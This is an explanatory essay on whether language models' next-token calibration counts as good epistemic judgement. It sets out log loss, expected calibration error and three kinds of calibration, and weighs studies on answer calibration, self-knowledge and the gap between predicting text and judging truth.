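# Whether next-token calibration in language models counts as an epistemic virtue

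## Two properties called calibration, and the argument that links them

A language model takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. In many models these probabilities closely match the actual frequencies, so about 70% of the words given a 70% chance of coming next do come next. Statisticians call a forecaster with this property calibrated. People also use the word for someone who is as sure of her claims as she ought to be. Some writers on AI treat a model's calibration over text as a sign of this kind of good judgement, and they expect the sign to grow stronger as models become more capable. Whether this is justified depends on whether the two uses of the word refer to the same property.

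### How a model comes by its probabilities

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

A base model has only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was pretrained to predict the next token in a document, using internet data and licensed data.

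Pretraining minimizes log loss, also called cross-entropy loss. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, whether or not the document is true. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 for a token given a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for one given 0.5, and 4.6 for one given 0.01. Over many documents, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each possible next token the probability with which it actually follows, which is roughly why pretraining produces calibration.

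Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on worked examples of helpful answers and then, usually, by reinforcement learning, with a reward that reflects human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or success at a task. Wagner and Abend (2025) note in *Express Your Doubts* that a reward scores a single output, not a distribution over outputs. Maximizing this reward alone would push the model to put all its probability on the best-scoring answer, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

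### Measuring calibration

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives a definition of calibration that fits any forecaster: of the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. This is a property of a set of predictions, so a single forecast of 70% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

Suppose a model answers 100 quiz questions. It gives 60 of its answers a probability of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.6, and 24 of those (60%) are right. A reliability diagram plots the two groups, with confidence along the bottom and the share correct up the side. The 0.6 group sits on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. The 0.9 group sits below the diagonal, which means overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average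 gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here that comes to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers but assigns each one a confidence of 0.72. Since 72 are right, its ECE is zero, which is lower than the first model's, but its confidence scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second model lacks resolution, the ability to separate cases that turn out true from cases that turn out false. ECE doesn't measure resolution, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count among its weaknesses, along with its sensitivity to how the researcher groups the answers.

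Gaps in real models can be far larger than 0.06. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results on multiple-choice practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% when its predecessor GPT-3.5 gave its answers a similar probability.

### Three kinds of calibration

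All of this leaves open what the predictions are about. For language models there are at least three options.

Next-token calibration is the agreement between a model's token probabilities and the tokens that follow in text. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), described in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023). It groups positions in a body of text by the probability of the model's top guess and compares that probability with how often the guess is correct. Because ECE averages over many contexts, a low score can hide large errors in particular ones. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses 55 English passages in which about 40 people guessed each next word. Scored against the word in the original passage, GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, had an ECE of 0.02, while the pooled human guesses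 had 0.14. Yet GPT-2's probabilities poorly matched the spread of human guesses in particular contexts. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance between GPT-2 and the human guesses was 0.64, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human sample. Ilia and Aziz conclude that researchers should stop relying on ECE to assess next-word probabilities. At the least, their result shows that a model can have a very low calibration error over text and still be too weak to be a useful source of information.

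Answer calibration concerns the meaning of a model's reply to a question. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call it semantic calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 replies to the same question and group them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group, and they check that group's answer against an answer key. If 35 of the 50 replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%, and the model is calibrated if about 70% of its most common answers at that level are correct. They need repeated samples because a single reply doesn't reveal this confidence.

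Assertion calibration is how closely the confidence a speaker, human or machine, expresses in claims matches the fraction of them that are true. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) measures it for the phrases radiologists use to say how sure they are of a finding, and for language models that pick a certainty phrase for an answer. The models did well on science exam questions and less well on questions that invite common misconceptions. Readers of a chatbot's reply have only this expressed confidence to go on, because they don't see the token probabilities.

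| | What the prediction is about | What counts as being right | Over which cases | Whose confidence it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token calibration | The next token of a text | The token is the one that follows in the document | Positions in a body of text | The model's, as a forecaster of text |
| Answer calibration | The meaning of the answer to a question | The most frequent answer agrees with an answer key | Questions in a test set | The model's, as a researcher infers it from repeated samples |
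| Assertion calibration | The truth of a claim | The claim is true | Claims that a speaker makes | The speaker's, as the speaker expresses it |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a single model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse.

The two properties are still easy to confuse, in large part because of multiple-choice tests. When the options are lettered, the whole answer is one token, so the probability of the token "B" is also the model's confidence in answer B. At that position, next-token calibration is the same as calibration about the answer. But a model that is well calibrated over text in general may be poorly calibrated at that position, just as a forecaster who is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about cookery can be calibrated over the two together.

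### The coupling argument

The argument that leads from calibration over text to good judgement has three steps:

1. Pretraining makes language models calibrated, and more so as they grow more capable.
2. Calibration is a central part of good judgement.
3. So pretraining makes a model's judgement grow along with its capability, and later failures of judgement come from post-training.

The first half of step 3 is the coupling claim, since it ties judgement to capability.

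Step 1 goes back largely to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They took it as known that language models give calibrated token probabilities, and tested models ranging in size from 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with size. It also depended on the format. The models had to see lettered options to be well calibrated, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration significantly worse. The medical comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which also used multiple-choice questions, fits the trend with size. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend on open questions. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, without written-out reasoning, but those with under a billion parameters did about as well as those with 70 billion,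 and more accurate models had no lower calibration error. So these experiments support the "more so" in step 1 for multiple-choice questions but not for open ones.

The same 2022 paper also moves towards step 2. Kadavath and colleagues want AI systems to be honest, which they argue requires a system to evaluate accurately how confident it should be in its own knowledge. They propose calibration as a way to "bootstrap towards self-knowledge". They treat this as a research programme and test it with further experiments instead of inferring self-knowledge from token probabilities alone.

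*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) comes closer to making the whole argument. It argues that if training by human feedback reliably degrades calibration, and calibration is a proxy for epistemic integrity, then that training may itself be suppressing visible uncertainty. It cites the 2022 paper as evidence of the degradation, but Kadavath and colleagues reported a milder finding there. Their RLHF models looked miscalibrated at first, but a simple temperature adjustment (one number that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities) made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

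OpenAI also found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining. The base model and the RLHF model scored equally well on average on multiple-choice questions. If the knowledge is already there before post-training, and calibration gets worse afterwards, it is natural to suppose that pretraining also produced good judgement and that post-training damaged it.

### The charge of equivocation

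An argument equivocates when it uses a word in different senses in different premises, so that the conclusion only seems to follow. The charge here is that "calibrated" means next-token calibration in step 1 and assertion calibration in step 2. With the definitions substituted for the word, the argument says that pretraining makes a model's token probabilities match the frequencies of tokens in text, that holding claims with a confidence that matches their truth is central to good judgement, and that pretraining therefore improves judgement. This argument lacks a premise linking the first kind of match to the second.

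Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas seldom mention the colour. Such a model may predict well which colour words appear in sentences about bananas, but anyone who took its probabilities as confidence about the fruit itself would wrongly conclude that bananas are usually green.

Wagner and Abend also raise a related objection to the evidence on post-training. Researchers often report a calibration failure after finding that an assistant's probability of producing an answer is higher than the answer's chance of being correct. Wagner and Abend call this "a category error". An assistant that aims at accuracy should give its best guess every time, even when the guess has only a 60% chance of being right, so the two probabilities need not match. If Wagner and Abend are right, some of the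 evidence for the second half of step 3 has little to do with judgement. Their objection does not affect the evidence about the confidence that assistants express in words.

The coupling argument could survive the charge of equivocation in two ways. Predicting text and judging claims might be the same property, in which case the change of meaning does no harm. Or they might be different properties, but having the first regularly brings the second with it. Such a link would be enough to answer the charge, but it is an extra premise that needs its own evidence, and that evidence would have to cover the claims people want a model's judgement on, not just exam questions. The coupling claim needs further support because it also says that judgement grows with capability. If a very small base model is already as well calibrated as a very large one, then whatever improves with capability is something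 other than calibration.

### Positions and open questions

Philosophers class this sort of judgement as an epistemic virtue, or intellectual virtue, which is a quality that makes someone good at getting to the truth. They disagree over whether a stable, reliable ability is enough, or whether a virtue must be a character trait that involves valuing truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the idea to language models through intellectual humility, which it defines, following the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, as awareness of one's cognitive limits together with modesty in expressing one's beliefs. On its account, a model with excellent internal probabilities could still lack this virtue, because the virtue also covers how the model expresses those probabilities in words.

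People take three positions on the coupling argument. One is that predicting text and judging claims are the same competence, because a model cannot predict what informed people write without tracking much of what they know. Another is that they are different tasks with different standards of success, which happen to overlap on exam questions. The third is that the answer depends on what a virtue is, so the same model may qualify under one theory and fail under another.

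The disagreement comes down to four questions:

- How much is calibration worth by itself, given that the model with a flat 0.72 has it?
- Do token probabilities express anyone's credence, that is, a degree of belief in a proposition, or do they only describe text?
- What does a calibrated predictor assert when it does not know the answer?
- Does judgement improve with capability, and what does post-training change?

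## The case that predicting text and judging claims are one competence

To predict the word that follows "The capital of Australia is", a model needs something very like the knowledge that Canberra is the capital. On the one-competence view, predicting that word and being suitably confident about the capital are the same ability, so the charge of equivocation fails.

One example isn't enough to support this view, since the likely next word and the true claim sometimes differ, as they do with the green bananas. The view also requires an explanation of why training on tokens should produce well-judged confidence in answers. Researchers have proposed one, part theorem and part conjecture, that begins with the arithmetic of log loss.

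### Why log loss is lowest at the true probabilities

Suppose that after a certain stretch of text a particular word comes next with true probability q, and a model gives it probability p. If everything else counts as "some other word", the model's expected loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this function is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is negative when p is below q, positive when p is above q, and zero only where the two are equal, so the expected loss has a single lowest point at p = q. The extra cost of predicting anything else is

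L(p) − L(q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For a whole vocabulary, the same calculation gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), with one term per token. If a word follows 60% of the time and the model assigns it a probability of 70%, the expected loss is about 0.696, compared with a minimum of 0.673, so the overconfidence adds about 0.023.

Statisticians call a loss proper if forecasting the true probability minimizes it on average. Absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), is not proper, because a forecaster facing a 60% chance would do best on average by announcing 100%.

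All this guarantees calibration only for a model that finds the true probabilities, and no real model does. An imperfect model can be badly calibrated even when its log loss is as low as it can get, though many people have assumed otherwise. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular programming library, claims that logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, is well calibrated by default because it optimizes log loss directly. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Half of the cases are negative, with a measurement spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are positive, with the measurement spread evenly between −1 and 3. A case between −1 and 1 has exactly a 50% chance of being positive, and any case outside that range is certain. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these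 probabilities, and the curve with the lowest log loss is badly calibrated. Predicting 0.5 for every case would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher log loss.

### What a miscalibrated model leaves unused

Low loss alone doesn't guarantee calibration, but Błasiok and colleagues found the condition that does, and it is much weaker than finding the true probabilities. A predictor is locally loss-optimal if no rule that changes its probabilities based only on their values, such as "replace every 0.7 with 0.6", lowers its expected loss. They prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal, for any proper loss with a single lowest point.

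If 70% of the cases given 0.7 turn out positive, then 0.7 is already the best single number for that group, because the loss is proper. The same is true of every other group. If only 60% of them turn out positive, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.023 per case. A miscalibrated model can therefore always be improved by a simple change like this one.

The proof does not require a good predictor. The quiz model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.72 passes the test because it uses only one number, and no other number would do better in its place.

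Real networks are at best nearly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It allows only repairs that change gradually, without jumps, since a network could carry those out with a few extra layers. For log loss they apply the repair to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and show that

2 × (calibration error)² ≤ loss that the best repair would save ≤ 4 × (calibration error)

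The calibration error here is a smoothed variant of expected calibration error (ECE). If the best gradual adjustment to the predictions would reduce log loss by only 0.0002, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

No one has proved that trained networks meet the condition. Błasiok and colleagues prove that they would if training amounted to minimizing a proper loss plus a mild penalty for complexity, which some theorists suspect but nobody has shown. They also offer two informal reasons to think that networks meet it. If a few more layers would noticeably cut the loss, the engineers building a state-of-the-art network would probably have added them. The training algorithm may also make such simple improvements on its own, a conjecture they describe as "informal and speculative".

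Their account fits the fact that an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated even though engineers trained them with a proper loss. Calibration depends on the loss on new examples, and those networks fitted small datasets so closely that low training loss no longer meant low loss on new examples. Language models train on huge amounts of text, often in a single pass, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text.

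This is a good explanation of next-token calibration. The one-competence view needs the same thing for answers.

### Asking a model about its own answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a language model's calibration extends to judging claims. An ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to weigh the options against one another, so they rewrote the questions to show a single proposed answer and asked the model whether it was true or false. On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, the biggest model was well calibrated in this format except for probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

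Kadavath and colleagues next tested whether models could judge their own answers. A model wrote an answer to a trivia question, a sum, a maths word problem or a programming task. It then saw the question again with that answer attached and chose between "True" and "False", and the probability it gave to "True" was called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) hovered around 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the models could already tell good answers from bad to some extent but needed help expressing this as probabilities.

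Models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people. They did better when shown five of their own attempts before being asked about one, at least for short answers. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that checking answers improves faster than producing them. This is probably their paper's most direct support for the idea that judgement grows with capability.

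Their last experiments concerned P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model estimates before proposing one. This took extra training, in which the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and taught an added output of the network to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, its predictions were very well calibrated. They also separated known from unknown questions well, scoring 0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

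Other subjects were harder. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on maths word problems and 0.606 on completing stories. The model was often poorly calibrated on these new tasks, mostly because it was underconfident. Training on more kinds of task raised all four scores, including the one for word problems, which were never part of the training.

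One result from this set fits the one-competence view particularly well because the model's confidence responded to relevant evidence, which is a large part of what people mean by judgement. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK), the estimated probability that it knew the answer, was 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%, although the model's P(IK) training had included no source documents.

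Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects a model's self-knowledge or only how hard a question is for anyone. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pretraining data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. On the questions only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the questions only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was more confident than the other on the questions it alone got right, but only by about 0.06, so the models showed some self-knowledge, though not a lot.

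A model's knowledge can also differ from its reports about that knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers "lignite" when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but answers that it doesn't know when "Do you know the answer?" comes before the question. On another question, the same model answers that it doesn't know when asked directly, but gives a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knows. Further training removed both inconsistencies. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that the mismatch happens but not how often.

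### From tokens to meanings

Kadavath and colleagues had to ask the model a second question, or train it further, to measure its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether that confidence is already present in a base model's ordinary replies, and why it would be. Their argument has several steps, some better supported than others.

They begin with the grouping of replies by meaning. Adding up a model's probabilities for all the replies in one group gives the probability of an answer:

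probability of answer k = Σ p(reply | question), over all replies that mean k

The largest of these sums is the model's confidence, and sampling gives an estimate of it. The theorem applies to any way of sorting replies into groups, such as by first letter or by length, so by itself it has no special connection to meaning or truth.

The theorem extends the earlier result about local loss optimality from single predictions to whole replies. Suppose a model's top answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where the model is 70% confident. The repair is to multiply the probability of every reply that gives the top answer by about 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities so they total 1. The top answer drops from 0.70 to 0.45, the rest stays at 0.30, and after rescaling the top answer has 0.60. The log loss on these questions again falls by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for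 every model and every set of questions, the model has perfect answer calibration exactly when no repair of this type, with a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, would lower its log loss on complete replies.

Nakkiran and colleagues next assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. They call this plausible because it doesn't require the model to be anywhere near the best possible one. As partial support, they cite a related 2024 theorem that minimizing loss over slightly larger networks achieves any improvement a small network could represent. But the theorem applies to the network with the lowest loss, which training may not find.

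It remains to say when the repair is easy. The difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time, while the repair concerns the finished reply. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, the model has to change its first token, and to do that it must estimate how likely each opening is to end in "Paris". Call this estimate g, and call the repair factor f. The weight of each possible next token then changes like this:

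new weight = old probability × (1 − g + f × g)

With f at 0.64, the opening "Paris" has g = 1, so its weight falls to 64% of its original value. The opening "Rome" has g = 0 and keeps its weight. "It's" could lead to either answer. If it leads to "Paris" 70% of the time, its weight falls to 75%, and the rest of the correction comes at the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model can make these adjustments if the model can compute g as it goes along. The proof covers only what a network can represent, and whether a model would learn such a circuit in training is conjecture.

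Their main claim, which they derive from these steps and label heuristic, is that a base model will have answer calibration if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't need to predict which answer is correct.

The questions must also resemble the training text, and the model must be locally loss-optimal on that kind of question in particular. Otherwise, errors in opposite directions on different kinds of question could cancel out, as with medicine and cookery. Nakkiran and colleagues think this condition usually holds, because a model can easily distinguish a trivia question from a maths problem and could learn a separate correction for each.

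### What the experiments found

They tested this in more than 650 evaluations, using base and post-trained models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets:

- GSM8K, which has maths word problems at primary-school level
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level maths
- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions
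- SimpleQA, factual questions that its makers chose because GPT models found them hard

Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions, with five worked examples in the prompt. The examples showed the model whether to reply in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with written-out reasoning (chain-of-thought). For maths, a program usually extracted the final answer from each reply and compared it with the others. For trivia and factual questions, another language model shortened the replies and grouped those with the same meaning.

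| Model and style of reply | What the theory predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, word or phrase | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base model, full sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base model, chain-of-thought (maths only) | No reason to expect calibration | Underconfident |
| Post-trained model, word, phrase or sentence | No reason to expect calibration | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
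| Post-trained model, chain-of-thought (maths only) | No reason to expect calibration | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the one-competence view. Nobody trained these models to be calibrated about answers, and the answers were open-ended, so lettered options can't explain the result. Calibration was also about the same whether a model replied "Paris" or with a whole sentence, as one would expect if it depends on the content of the answer.

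The chain-of-thought results fit this case much less well. Base models that were calibrated on maths when they answered immediately lost their calibration when they worked through the problem first. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can't predict where its reasoning will lead until it has done the reasoning, so the condition for calibration fails. The base models erred by being underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over various wrong ones, the most common answer is right but the measured confidence is only 60%.

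A defender of the one-competence view could reply that this measure treats any variation between attempts as doubt, and that a model might be suitably confident at the end of a single piece of reasoning. That may be true, but these experiments don't test it. They support a link between prediction and confidence only for answers a model can give straight away, and much of what people call judgement consists of thinking a question through first.

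Post-training had mixed effects on calibration. The cleanest comparison involves three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained further on example conversations, and a version that then also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies where one is preferred to the other. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because training on examples still uses log loss and DPO uses a different objective. It also suggests that the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is worded too broadly. Nakkiran and colleagues write there that "instruction-tuning procedures systematically break this calibration", but training on example conversations is also instruction tuning. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training,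 but it doesn't rule it out.

They found that more accurate base models are no better calibrated, using accuracy as a proxy for scale because developers often don't publish training details. Kadavath and colleagues did see calibration improve with size, but even they found no clear relation between accuracy and calibration across BIG-Bench tasks.

A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points on average, while one that is right 40% of the time can be overconfident by up to 60. Among overconfident models, the more accurate ones will therefore tend to have lower calibration error even if their confidence is no better judged. Nakkiran and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what this limit produces. Anyone who wants to show that calibration improves with capability has to rule out this effect.

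They also tested their main claim directly by checking whether a model can predict its own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers to GSM8K questions without writing anything else first. Testing each model in three reply styles gave 15 data points, and calibration was better where the answers were easier to predict. All but one of the cases that were hard to predict and badly calibrated used chain-of-thought, so the correlation may show little more than the difference between reasoning and not reasoning. The exception, the smallest model replying in full sentences, does support the theory, because it was hard to predict and badly calibrated without chain-of-thought.

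Nakkiran and colleagues expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because it doesn't resemble the training text in the way their argument requires. Kadavath and colleagues had found large models well calibrated on those questions, but only tested them with the answer options shown. The 2025 experiments also don't cover what models say about their own confidence, so they don't test assertion calibration.

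### From calibrated answers to a judging agent

Nakkiran and colleagues describe answer calibration as one way to measure how close a model's output distribution is to the distribution of its training text. They make no claim about virtue or good judgement. The one-competence view needs the further premise that assigning probabilities to answers in this way amounts to judging them.

The best argument for that premise rests on how the probabilities behave. In the right conditions they vary from question to question, match the rate of correct answers at each level of confidence, and rise when relevant evidence appears. If a person's confidence behaved like this, we would call it judgement, and it seems arbitrary to refuse the word because the ability came from predicting text. The argument assumes that an answer key can stand in for the truth, which opponents dispute. It also combines evidence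 from different set-ups, since the response to evidence came from models with extra training for P(IK) and the answer calibration came from plain base models.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, go further and argue that suitably trained language models can be epistemic agents, which hold beliefs and revise them rationally. Beyond calibration, they require an agent's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability and logic, and to change in the right way when new evidence comes in. They argue that a system that behaves like this can be treated as a believer, drawing on the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it.

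The idea was tested on small models trained from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences only say which of two items comes first in an ordering of 200. Nothing comes before itself, two items can't each come before the other, and if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. These rules make incoherence easy to detect. For example, a model that gives "a comes before b" a probability of 0.9 should give "b comes before a" a probability of 0.1.

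After pretraining on consistent texts, the models still had inconsistent beliefs. Betz and Richardson then had the models write texts expressing their current beliefs and trained them on those texts. The beliefs became steadily more coherent over repeated rounds of this self-training. When the researchers introduced new evidence, models that kept training themselves also adjusted related beliefs, roughly following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Models without self-training did not stay coherent.

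This one example is enough to prove Betz and Richardson's claim, which is only that some suitably trained model can have these skills. Their models learned from text prediction alone, in both pretraining and self-training, so a rational pattern of belief can come from predicting words. But a set of beliefs about an ordering can be perfectly coherent and still wrong, and an ordering of 200 items is far simpler than medicine or politics.

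The failure after pretraining matters more for the coupling claim. Betz and Richardson concluded from earlier studies that the pretrained language models of the time were too inconsistent in their output to count as believers, let alone epistemic agents. Models have improved enormously since then, so that conclusion may be out of date, but Betz and Richardson's own experiment raises a problem that doesn't depend on it. A supporter of the one-competence view would expect pretraining to remove incoherence as it does miscalibration, since both should leave an easy improvement unused. Yet the incoherence survived pretraining, even though the training text was consistent and the logic had only a handful of rules.

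## The case that predicting text and judging claims are different tasks

Log loss does not measure whether a text is true. On the different-tasks view, token probabilities therefore estimate what someone will write next, while a judgement estimates whether a claim is true. The two estimates often match because people often write true things, but a model could predict text perfectly and still be bad at judging claims.

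### A perfect predictor of text

Suppose a body of text contains many answers to each of 100 questions, and on every question 70% of the writers give the same answer. To keep things simple, each answer is one token. A perfect predictor gives the most common answer a probability of 0.7, and its next-token calibration is perfect, because that answer does follow 70% of the time. Whether it is also calibrated about the truth depends on how many of the 100 common answers are true:

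| Common answers that are true | Probability from the predictor | Calibration over text | Calibration about truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 0.7 | Perfect | Underconfident by 25 points |
| 70 of 100 | 0.7 | Perfect | Perfect |
| 40 of 100 | 0.7 | Perfect | Overconfident by 30 points |

The text is identical in all three rows, so training would produce the same model each time. Log loss penalizes a model for matching the truth instead of the text. If all the other answers count as one, the perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.61 per answer. Raising its probability to 0.95, to match the truth in the top row, would increase the loss to 0.93, and lowering it to 0.4, to match the bottom row, would increase it to 0.79.

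A perfect predictor of text is calibrated about truth only if, for every value of s, common answers that make up a share s of the answers in the corpus are true a fraction s of the time. Pretraining does not ensure this.

The share of people who give an answer can be lower or higher than the chance that the answer is correct. Suppose many people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. About 70% will give the right answer, but the majority will be right 92% of the time with 11 people and almost always with 101. Wagner and Abend point out that the share of people who give an answer therefore understates its chance of being correct. They add that this "wisdom of the crowd" works in some domains and not in others. It fails when people copy the same mistake from one another, so a false answer can also have a 70% share.

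Real models are not perfect predictors, and part of their uncertainty is their own ignorance. A model may give an answer 0.7 because it hasn't learned what people write, even if they all write the same thing. The comparison between text and truth still works, as long as the model is calibrated over text. Take all the answers to which it gives the same probability, and call an answer "written" if it is the one that actually comes next:

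share true − probability = share true but not written − share written but false

This difference is 0.285 − 0.035 = 0.25 in the top row of the table and 0.12 − 0.42 = −0.30 in the bottom row. Calibration over text carries over to truth when both kinds of mismatch are rare or happen to cancel out.

Even a model's match with text may hold only on average. Ilia and Aziz found that GPT-2's probabilities were far from the distribution of human guesses in particular contexts. They also tested BLOOM, a model more than a thousand times bigger, and its average distance from the human guesses was 0.61, hardly better than GPT-2's 0.64. So if a model gives an answer to a particular question a probability of 0.7, that may not even be a good estimate of the share of people who would give that answer.

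### Completions, responses and events

Wagner and Abend make the case in general terms in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They start from the statistical distinction between distribution estimation, which means producing probabilities that match the source of some data, and response prediction, which means giving a single output that is then scored as right or wrong.

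Estimating probabilities accurately and guessing outcomes correctly are goals that conflict even for a coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a good estimator gives heads a probability of 0.6. Someone who has to guess each toss does best by saying heads every time, and will be right 60% of the time. If they instead matched their guesses to the probabilities, saying heads on a random 60% of tosses, they would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

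With language models there is a further gap, between what happens and what people write about it. Wagner and Abend therefore distinguish three distributions that someone might want from a model:

| Distribution | What the probabilities should match | The coin that lands heads 60% of the time | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | How people continue such a text | However often writers mention heads, which may be more than 60% | Continuing a story |
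| Responses | The best answer, which gets nearly all the probability | Heads every time | Answering a question |
| Events | How often things happen | Heads 60% of the time | Estimating a risk |

Completions match events if the writers saw what happened and always reported it faithfully, but that isn't true of the green bananas. Wagner and Abend also cite experiments by Gupta and colleagues (2025) in which models favoured heads even when told the coin was fair, apparently because "heads" is the more common word in the training text.

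The conditions are harder to meet when the writers haven't seen the outcome and have to predict it. Their estimates must be right, and they must also write each outcome as often as they expect it to happen. Sensible forecasters don't write that way. Suppose there is a 60% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and every forecaster is asked for one word. They should all write "rain" every day, so a perfect predictor of their text would give "rain" a probability of 1, although it rains on only about 60 of the days. These forecasters are honest and well informed, so better sources would not remove the difference.

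Wagner and Abend list several studies that they think confuse these distributions. Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probabilities a model gives to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with those it gives when asked which word is most likely to come next. They held that a perfect model would give the same probabilities both times. Wagner and Abend disagree because, if "are" follows in most texts but not all, its probability as a completion should reflect that. As an answer to the question, "are" is correct and should get a probability near 1. They find the same confusion in one of their own earlier papers.

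Another example concerns confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) considered two replies to the question of when a man called Mark Bils was born. One gives a date, and the other gives the same date but adds that the speaker isn't sure. They compared how decisive a model's wording was with the probability it gave to its answer, and treated a large gap as a failure to convey uncertainty. Wagner and Abend's point about best guesses applies here too, so a model with only one plausible date should give it every time, however unsure it is.

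A third study, by Baan and colleagues (2022), comes closest to the corpus-share example. For tasks on which human annotators disagree, it counted a model as calibrated if its probabilities matched the proportions of annotators who chose each label. By that definition, a model that matches the annotators is calibrated even when most of them are wrong. Some of the same researchers later distinguished confidence from human variation.

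In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails (2025) tested the gap between responses and events more directly. They gave two assistants, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, ten prompts with known odds, such as rolling a six-sided die. Both models always gave a possible outcome, but their token probabilities consistently diverged from the theoretical ones. The true probabilities are not in doubt, and the models very likely had the relevant facts, since the odds of a die are widely known. Both models had been post-trained, so the result doesn't carry over directly to base models.

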